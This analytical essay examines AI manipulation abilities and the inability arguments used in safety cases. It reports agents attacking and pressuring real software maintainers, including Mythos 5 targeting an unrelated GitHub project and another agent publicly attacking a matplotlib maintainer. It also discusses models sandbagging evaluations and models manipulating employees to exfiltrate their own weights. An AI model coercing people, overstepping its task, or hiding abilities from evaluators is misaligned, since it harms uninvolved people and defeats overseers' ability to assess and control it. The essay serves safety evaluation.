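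The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that researchers gave the model a summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. In some versions they edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall.

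This weakens the defence that the model made an honest mistake. It doesn't settle what the model "believed", since a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its actions. These replications were also simulations, so a model that called the targets simulated was right about the replication, even if its stated reasons were bad. Järviniemi and colleagues argue that evaluators should still treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure.

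Whether the agent treated the exercise as a game matters less for judging its skill than for judging its motive. The maintainer was a real person with a real project to protect, so the refusal is evidence about the agent's persuasiveness either way. But if the agent did treat it as a game, it may have taken less care than it could have, and its failure would then understate its ability.

Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that in Anthropic's own analysis, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from a chosen point in the transcript, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. Because the replays started partway through the transcript, 83% is not the chance that Mythos 5 would attack from a fresh start. The gap between the models is more informative, because it suggests that the situation alone did not produce the behaviour.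 However, Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from several developers.

Both organisations were reporting on themselves. AISI admits that it had no system designed to monitor the evaluation live and that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access. These admissions are believable because they are embarrassing. However, AISI also describes the incident as the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover, so it has some reason to stress how new and serious it was. It declined to give interviews to Scientific American, which published *AI agents went rogue again*. Outsiders can't easily check the original exchanges either, because AISI worked with GitHub, which hosts the project, to remove what the agent had left there. AISI says it intends to have METR review the incident independently.

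According to The Indian Express, Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. The incident doesn't show whether this is true, because the company's usual safeguards were off.

Anthropic (2026) describes a cruder attempt to pressure another software maintainer, who works on matplotlib, a widely used plotting library. After he rejected an autonomous agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. CIA trainers discourage such coercion. In both incidents the agent began with a request and turned to pressure when it met resistance, so we can learn little from either about whether an agent could handle a willing source for months.

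### What intelligence practitioners expect

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy group, expects intelligence services to soon use AI for the slow work that these agents skipped. *The Digital Case Officer*, which SCSP published in September 2025, looks one to three years ahead and describes a role for AI in every stage of recruitment.

In SCSP's plan, AI would search public and commercial data for people with useful access and rank them by motive and vulnerability. It would then build psychological profiles and keep up conversations under false identities, possibly hundreds at a time. It would fit each recruitment pitch to the person's grievances. During handling, it would give the source security advice and warn a human officer about signs of stress.

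These are expectations, not results. SCSP drew them from its own research and from workshops with intelligence officials, former practitioners, lawyers and people from the AI industry. The report opens with a story, written by a language model, in which an AI system finds a discontented researcher, chats with him anonymously for about a week and then passes him to a human officer. The report cites the same Humint Labs web page for what AI can already do in choosing recruitment targets and in detecting deception from faces, which is thin support for such large claims.

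SCSP also cites a survey by the security company McAfee in which more than one in three people said an AI chatbot posing as a person had approached someone they knew in an online scam. The true figure could be higher or lower, because McAfee sells protection against such threats and people are poor at judging whether they are dealing with an AI. In the seven-day experiment by Gressel and colleagues, nearly all of the participants who suspected the AI decided that it was human.

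The SCSP report contradicts itself about trust. It calls building the trust needed for someone to betray their country a process "that an algorithm cannot perform". A few paragraphs later, it describes an AI keeping a conversation going for months "until trust is established". SCSP may have two kinds of trust in mind. An AI might build enough for a target to keep chatting, while only a person could create the bond that makes someone risk prison or death. The report's later statement that "deep personal trust" will always require a human fits this reading, but SCSP never says where one kind ends and the other begins.

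The evidence contradicts the broad version of the claim. In the seven-day experiment, participants felt they could confide in the AI more than in its human counterpart, and workers in the compounds routinely used ChatGPT to draft the messages that build trust. No published experiment has tested the narrow version, that nobody would commit a serious betrayal for an AI, so "cannot" is too strong, although nobody has shown that an AI can. Some recruitments may not need such a bond, as Ames's case and the online job adverts suggest.

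SCSP makes the opposite mistake by claiming that an AI never forgets a detail and can keep up false stories without slipping. The AI in the seven-day experiment forgot a participant's name, and Mythos 5 had to change its explanation when someone found the malicious code. Better software can fix forgotten names, but a perfect memory would not have made Mythos 5's story more believable to someone who had read the code.

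The contradiction about trust may come from the report's two aims. SCSP wants intelligence services to adopt AI quickly, which gives it a reason to describe the technology as powerful. It also wants to reassure case officers that AI will not replace them, and former practitioners took part in the workshops. The recommendations show a similar tension. The report says the services can no longer take "an incremental approach" but then proposes pilot projects and a gradual rollout.

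### Why people keep the final steps

SCSP would require a human to make the final choice of target, decide whether to recruit, and approve any dangerous task for a source. Most of its reasons concern responsibility. If a recruited source supplies false information that leads to a disaster, or is caught and executed, someone has to answer for the decision. An AI might also exploit a bereavement or pretend to be in love because that seemed most efficient. And a source who learned they had risked their life for a machine might feel betrayed and stop cooperating.

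Only the last of these reasons concerns whether the operation would work, and it applies only if the source finds out. The others would apply equally to an AI better at recruitment than any human officer, so they are good reasons for a government to keep control but not evidence that AI lacks the skill. They would give a gang or a misaligned model no reason to hold back.

Managers at the fraud compounds have a more practical reason to keep software out of the Sinker phase. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that this phase needs improvisation, careful reading of emotions and quick responses to resistance, and that a mistake can waste weeks of work. But managers also keep ordinary trafficked workers away from this phase, which is the most valuable, so their rule against software is better evidence of their caution than of what a model can do. They may also want as few people as possible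 near the money.

Human control of the last step may also be a weaker safeguard than it seems. If an AI has spent months preparing the target to agree, the officer who approves the recruitment is relying on the AI's own record of a relationship the officer took no part in. SCSP wants every message logged for this reason, but an officer supervising 100 conversations in an eight-hour day would have less than five minutes for each.

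## What a missing skill proves: the logic of inability arguments

Managers at the fraud compounds keep software away from the final phase because a mistake could lose them a victim. A company whose staff work alongside a new model needs a better reason than the managers' caution to believe that the model could not manipulate them. In July 2025, Dassanayake and colleagues described how the company could argue this in a safety case. In their example, the main claim is that the risk of the model copying its own weights to an outside computer is at most one in a million per year. The model might do so by hacking or by manipulating an employee, so the company has to rule out both. The simplest way to rule out manipulation is to argue that the model is incapable of it.

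### Testing the whole attack

Dassanayake and colleagues think a direct inability argument needs tests on people, because no other test of manipulation is realistic. The example standard is 99% confidence that the AI's success rate on each task is below 0.1%.

Meeting that standard takes many volunteers. If the true success rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no success in n independent attempts would be 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 1% only after about 4,600 attempts. The company therefore needs about 4,600 failures in a row on each task, or about 6,600 attempts if one succeeds. The seven-day experiment by Gressel and colleagues finished with 22 participants. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a much larger test, in which 421 people talked to a model instructed to persuade them. Even if the model had influenced none of them, the result would have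 ruled out only success rates above about 1.1%.

A low success rate per attempt can still add up to a high risk per year. The paper gives the one-in-a-million yearly limit and the 0.1% threshold as separate examples, but a model that succeeded in 0.1% of attempts would stay within that limit only if it made about one attempt every thousand years. Even a company that passed the test would have to rely mostly on safeguards, or on evidence that the model hardly ever tries.

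When Dassanayake and colleagues wrote, nobody had tested whether a model could manipulate people in order to disable oversight or obtain sensitive data. Researchers had studied only simpler settings. Realistic tests face ethical limits, which makes an indirect argument attractive.

### Three abilities and 13 skills

The indirect argument in the manipulation safety case depends on the model's situational awareness, strategic planning and theory of mind. The company would test each skill with a separate set of benchmarks and decide beforehand which scores are low enough to be reassuring. For situational awareness, Dassanayake and colleagues suggest private tests of whether the model knows the company's structure, which employees have administrative privileges and where its own weights are stored.

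The three abilities overlap with the 13 skills from the stages of recruitment, but each list catches things that the other misses.

| General ability | Stage-based skills it partly covers | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | Target selection, avoiding discovery | Knowing what it is, where it runs and whether it is in a test |
| Strategic planning | Planning over weeks, remembering, hand-over | Pursuing one plan across copies that share no memory |
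| Theory of mind | Assessing motives, reading reactions, rapport | Predicting how events will change what someone believes |

Situational awareness is the most important skill to add. Human case files don't mention it because a case officer already knows that he is a person and that the meeting isn't a test. A model has to work this out, and a mistake can ruin its plan. For example, Mythos 5 tried to deceive a software maintainer whose project had nothing to do with its task.

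The general abilities don't clearly cover a credible identity, isolation, incremental commitment, the decisive request or handling, and they cover rapport only partly. A company that tested only theory of mind could miss the appeal that the AI characters in the closeness experiment had even though they couldn't react to anyone.

Both lists also omit resources. Dassanayake and colleagues divide manipulation into persuasion, deception and incentives, which include bribes. They think a few ambitious employees might compromise security in return for an extreme personal reward. Whether an employee would believe a model's promise of such a reward depends less on the model's social skill than on what it could plausibly deliver.

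Another of their scenarios hardly resembles espionage. An employee comes to believe that the model deserves moral consideration and that the company's restrictions wrong it, so they argue openly for its freedom. They may win over colleagues without any further prompting. A stage-based test could give the model low marks for isolating people and keeping them quiet, but the model would need neither skill in this scenario.

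### The argument as two premises

For any skill S, the indirect argument runs as follows:

1. If the process succeeds, the operator has skill S.
2. The model does not have skill S.
3. Therefore the process will not succeed with the model as its operator.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The argument works in only one direction, since a model that has S may still fail for other reasons. Google DeepMind relies on this asymmetry when it tests models with multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry. It calls the information in these questions "necessary, but not sufficient" for causing harm, so a low score is somewhat reassuring, but a high score is only weak evidence that a model could cause harm.

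Doubts about the two premises add up. A company that is 90% sure of each may, in the worst case, be only 80% sure that both are true. To be 99% sure of both, its doubts must total no more than 1%. That is a demanding standard for claims about human behaviour, and the first premise is usually harder to defend.

Dassanayake and colleagues rank indirect arguments below direct ones because an indirect argument assumes that the list of skills covers every mechanism the model might use, whereas a direct test lets the model try any approach. Human cases can't confirm that assumption, since even a hundred successes with skill S show only that those operators used it. A single success without S, however, shows that S isn't necessary.

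Of the three general abilities, theory of mind is a better basis for an inability argument than planning, which is replaceable.

Strengths can also compensate for weaknesses. Dassanayake and colleagues give the example of a model with sophisticated theory of mind and limited planning, which might still manipulate people effectively in short interactions. If so, the planning it lacks isn't necessary for that kind of manipulation, and the first premise is false in that case. A threshold that was safe for earlier models may be unsafe for a new model that plans no better but understands people much better.

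Their safety case partly deals with this by requiring low scores on all three abilities. The company then doesn't have to prove that each ability is indispensable, only that an operator who is weak at all three would fail, which is much easier to believe. But once a model does well on any of the three, the company has to show that the remaining weaknesses would still make it fail.

The second premise depends on what counts as "the model". If a company gives its office assistant a memory like the one in the seven-day experiment, perhaps for convenience, any argument based on the assistant's lack of memory fails, even though nobody has retrained the model. A human partner can also supply the missing skill, as managers in the fraud compounds do when they write the plan. The target can supply it too, by reminding the assistant what they agreed last week.

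Dassanayake and colleagues would set the thresholds low enough to allow for tools, further training and scaffolding that are added after the test. The company would have to guess how much those will help. *Safety Cases* (2024) uses a stricter definition, under which an inability argument must hold in any realistic setting, even if the model runs on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. That definition leaves fewer loopholes but makes the second premise harder to establish.

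Results from cybersecurity show why a company would also want direct tests of the whole process. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in a Google DeepMind set that mostly tested single steps of an attack, which would have left little basis for an argument from missing skills. But the model solved none of the 13 challenges in a newer set that simulated attacks from start to finish. The newer challenges may have been harder in other ways, so combining the steps may not have been the only obstacle. There is no comparable test for staged manipulation, so a company whose model had acquired every skill on the list could not use one to show that the model still failed at the whole process.

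### One target and a thousand

Suppose that a model wants the help of one particular engineer. It has a 50% chance of starting a regular conversation, and if it does, a 40% chance of winning the engineer's trust. After that it has a 30% chance of getting a small favour, a 20% chance of getting the harmful act and a 20% chance of keeping the engineer quiet for as long as it needs. Each figure assumes that the earlier stages succeeded, so multiplying them gives the chance of completing all five:

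0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0024

The model has a 0.24% chance of success, and the company could reasonably say that it will almost certainly fail to recruit this engineer. If the model can approach 1,000 people instead, and each attempt is independent of the others, the chance that it recruits at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0024)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.91

About 289 people would be enough for an even chance of recruiting someone. If the model became much worse at one stage, so that its chance of getting someone to commit the harmful act fell from 20% to 2%, it would still have a 21% chance of recruiting at least one of the 1,000 people. More attempts can make up for a weak skill, but not if the model completely lacks a skill it needs.

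Real attempts are seldom independent, because a suspicious target may warn the others. Suppose the model approaches people one at a time and a single alarm ends the campaign. If p is the chance of success with each person and w the chance that the person raises the alarm, with enough targets the chance of succeeding before the first alarm is close to p / (p + w).

| Chance that each target raises the alarm | Chance of at least one success among up to 1,000 targets |
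|---|---|
| 0 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 68% |
| 1% | 19% |
| 5% | 4.6% |

Even a small chance that someone will raise the alarm makes a large difference, if someone acts on it. A model that approached everybody at once would be harder to stop, because one person might agree before another's warning arrived.

Targets can resemble each other too. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a company's security training has made all its staff immune and a 10% chance that it has failed. If it has failed, the model succeeds with 2.4% of them. The chance for any one employee is still 0.24%, but the chance of recruiting at least one of 1,000 is now about 10%, because somebody almost certainly gives in if the training has failed. A success rate measured on unrelated volunteers therefore doesn't determine the risk to a particular workforce.

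A company needs far more evidence to show that a model cannot recruit anyone than to show that it cannot recruit a particular person. Which claim the company needs to support depends partly on how it controls access. If only six engineers could release the weights, the model in the example would have about a 1.4% chance of recruiting at least one of them, assuming independence. If two named engineers both had to approve the release, the chance of recruiting both would be about one in 174,000. The real chance is probably higher, because a model that had won over one engineer could ask that person to persuade the other.

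### Scores that are too low

The second premise also fails if a test misses a skill that the model has. Developers usually train models to refuse requests to manipulate people, so a poor result may reflect refusal instead of inability. Dassanayake and colleagues recommend testing a version without that training, or training the model further to bring the ability out.

The standard inability argument in *Safety Cases* also depends on a red team, testers who play the attackers. They look for ways to cause harm and design tasks that a model would have to pass to use those methods. The argument holds only if these testers are about as good at finding strategies as real attackers. Google DeepMind admits in its framework that outsiders may put significantly more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the company puts into assessing the risk. The gap could be especially large for staged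 manipulation, because fraudsters, unlike testers, can practise on real victims for months.

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If it recognised an evaluation, it could hide an ability so that it would avoid restrictions or further training. This is a particular problem for tests of manipulation because, as Dassanayake and colleagues point out, deceiving the evaluators is itself a form of manipulation. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of inability when the model is more skilful.

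Evaluators can check for sandbagging by varying the test setting and the signs that the model is being monitored, since the same level of weakness would be hard to fake everywhere. They can also add random noise to the model's internal values. A model that lacks the ability should get gradually worse, while one that is hiding it often improves at first because the noise disrupts the concealment. If neither check finds anything, sandbagging becomes less likely, but Dassanayake and colleagues warn that such methods cannot give complete assurance.

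Evaluators already have to deal with models that notice tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on that report, Zvi Mowshowitz says that the model's awareness of evaluations is much higher. He finds the evidence mixed on how much this affects the results. A model can deliberately underperform only on tests if it can tell when it is being tested, though it may notice a test without underperforming.

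### Why evidence of inability expires

Dassanayake and colleagues judged in 2025 that the models then available "probably lack" the ability to run sustained manipulation campaigns in the real world, and concluded that safety cases for those models could rely on that inability. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence at the time, but newer models have since replaced those.

The evidence on planning has aged the most. The paper cites a 2025 study by Kwa and colleagues for the finding that leading models struggled with long-term planning and competing objectives, along with test environments from 2023 and 2024. Claude Mythos Preview has since reached the limit of METR's mainly software-based tasks. Nobody can therefore use the 2025 finding to argue that a 2026 model couldn't plan a recruitment, although the newer result doesn't show that it could. The paper's benchmarks for theory of mind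 and situational awareness date mostly from 2024 and need the same caution.

Google DeepMind made an indirect inability argument in November 2025. Outside testers had found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. The company judged severe harm very unlikely because the model wasn't good enough at stealth and situational awareness, having solved only 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges. In one challenge, an agent has to write a long answer when its settings allow only short ones, so it must notice the limit and change the settings.

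According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), released three months later, the next version solved that challenge and two others almost every time, which no earlier model had done consistently. The new model was still inconsistent on the other challenges and about as good at stealth as its predecessor. The company again found that the model had not reached the level of concern, but this conclusion now depended more on its weakness at stealth.

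Developers know that these results go out of date. Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below the dangerous level, leaving a "safety buffer". If a model stays under the threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular test will reach the dangerous level. This assumption is sound if abilities improve steadily, but Dassanayake and colleagues cite research suggesting that abilities often emerge suddenly. Google DeepMind says it may test more often if rapid progress makes the buffer too small.

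A developer can also apply old evidence to a new model. For *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, Google DeepMind relied on its full assessment of Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had reached none of the company's capability levels. This saves a lot of work and is sensible if little has changed. But Google DeepMind's framework lists a model's origin, size and performance on general benchmarks among the factors for deciding whether a new assessment is needed, and these three may not reflect a change in the model's manner. In a four-week experiment by Kirk and colleagues, making the same model warmer increased people's attachment to it.

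### Inability claims about manipulation in 2026

At least two developers relied on inability arguments when they assessed manipulation in 2026. In April, Google DeepMind wrote in its framework that a model that reaches none of the capability levels is acceptable because it "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to severe harm. This general rule covers manipulation as well as weapons and hacking.

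Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro remained below the alert threshold for manipulation. The model's largest effect on beliefs was an odds ratio of 3.6 compared with a method that didn't use AI. At that ratio, if 20% of people changed their minds with the other method, about 47% would do so with the model. The model can clearly influence people. The company claims that this influence falls short of what severe, large-scale harm would require, but readers can't tell how far short because the model card doesn't give the threshold.

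An effect too small to cause harm on that scale could still win over one well-placed engineer. Google DeepMind requires deployment safeguards against misuse, the category that includes manipulation, only when it releases a model externally. A low manipulation result therefore doesn't settle whether a model could manipulate the staff who work with it, which is the question Dassanayake and colleagues ask.

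For some risks, the inability argument may be getting harder to make. Mowshowitz reports that Google's summary for Gemini 4 Argon "cannot rule out various thresholds". Google DeepMind's policy is to apply safeguards when it can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level.

The inability claim in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) rests on much less evidence. It relies on MakeMeSay, a game in which one model, the attacker, tries to get another to say a secret codeword. The attacker has 15 turns, can't use the word itself, and loses if the other model guesses it. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a smaller model, Grok 3 Mini. Because it won so rarely at a "particularly simple" game, xAI concludes that Grok 4.20 does not pose significant risks from advanced persuasion.

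That conclusion requires the premise that anybody who can manipulate people can win this game. The system card offers no evidence for it, and a fraudster who has talked dozens of people out of their savings might well be bad at word games. The opponent was another language model, which has no savings or job to lose and may be wary of different things than a person would be. The older Grok 4 won 13% of its games, more than its successor. The card doesn't report the number of games, so the difference could be chance, but it could also mean the game measures something other than persuasive ability.

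Akbulut and colleagues criticise single manipulation scores as uninterpretable. Even taken at face value, an 8% success rate does not show inability, because a model with that rate would have about a 90% chance of winning at least once in 28 independent games. The danger xAI describes is large-scale disinformation, in which an operator could make far more than 28 attempts.
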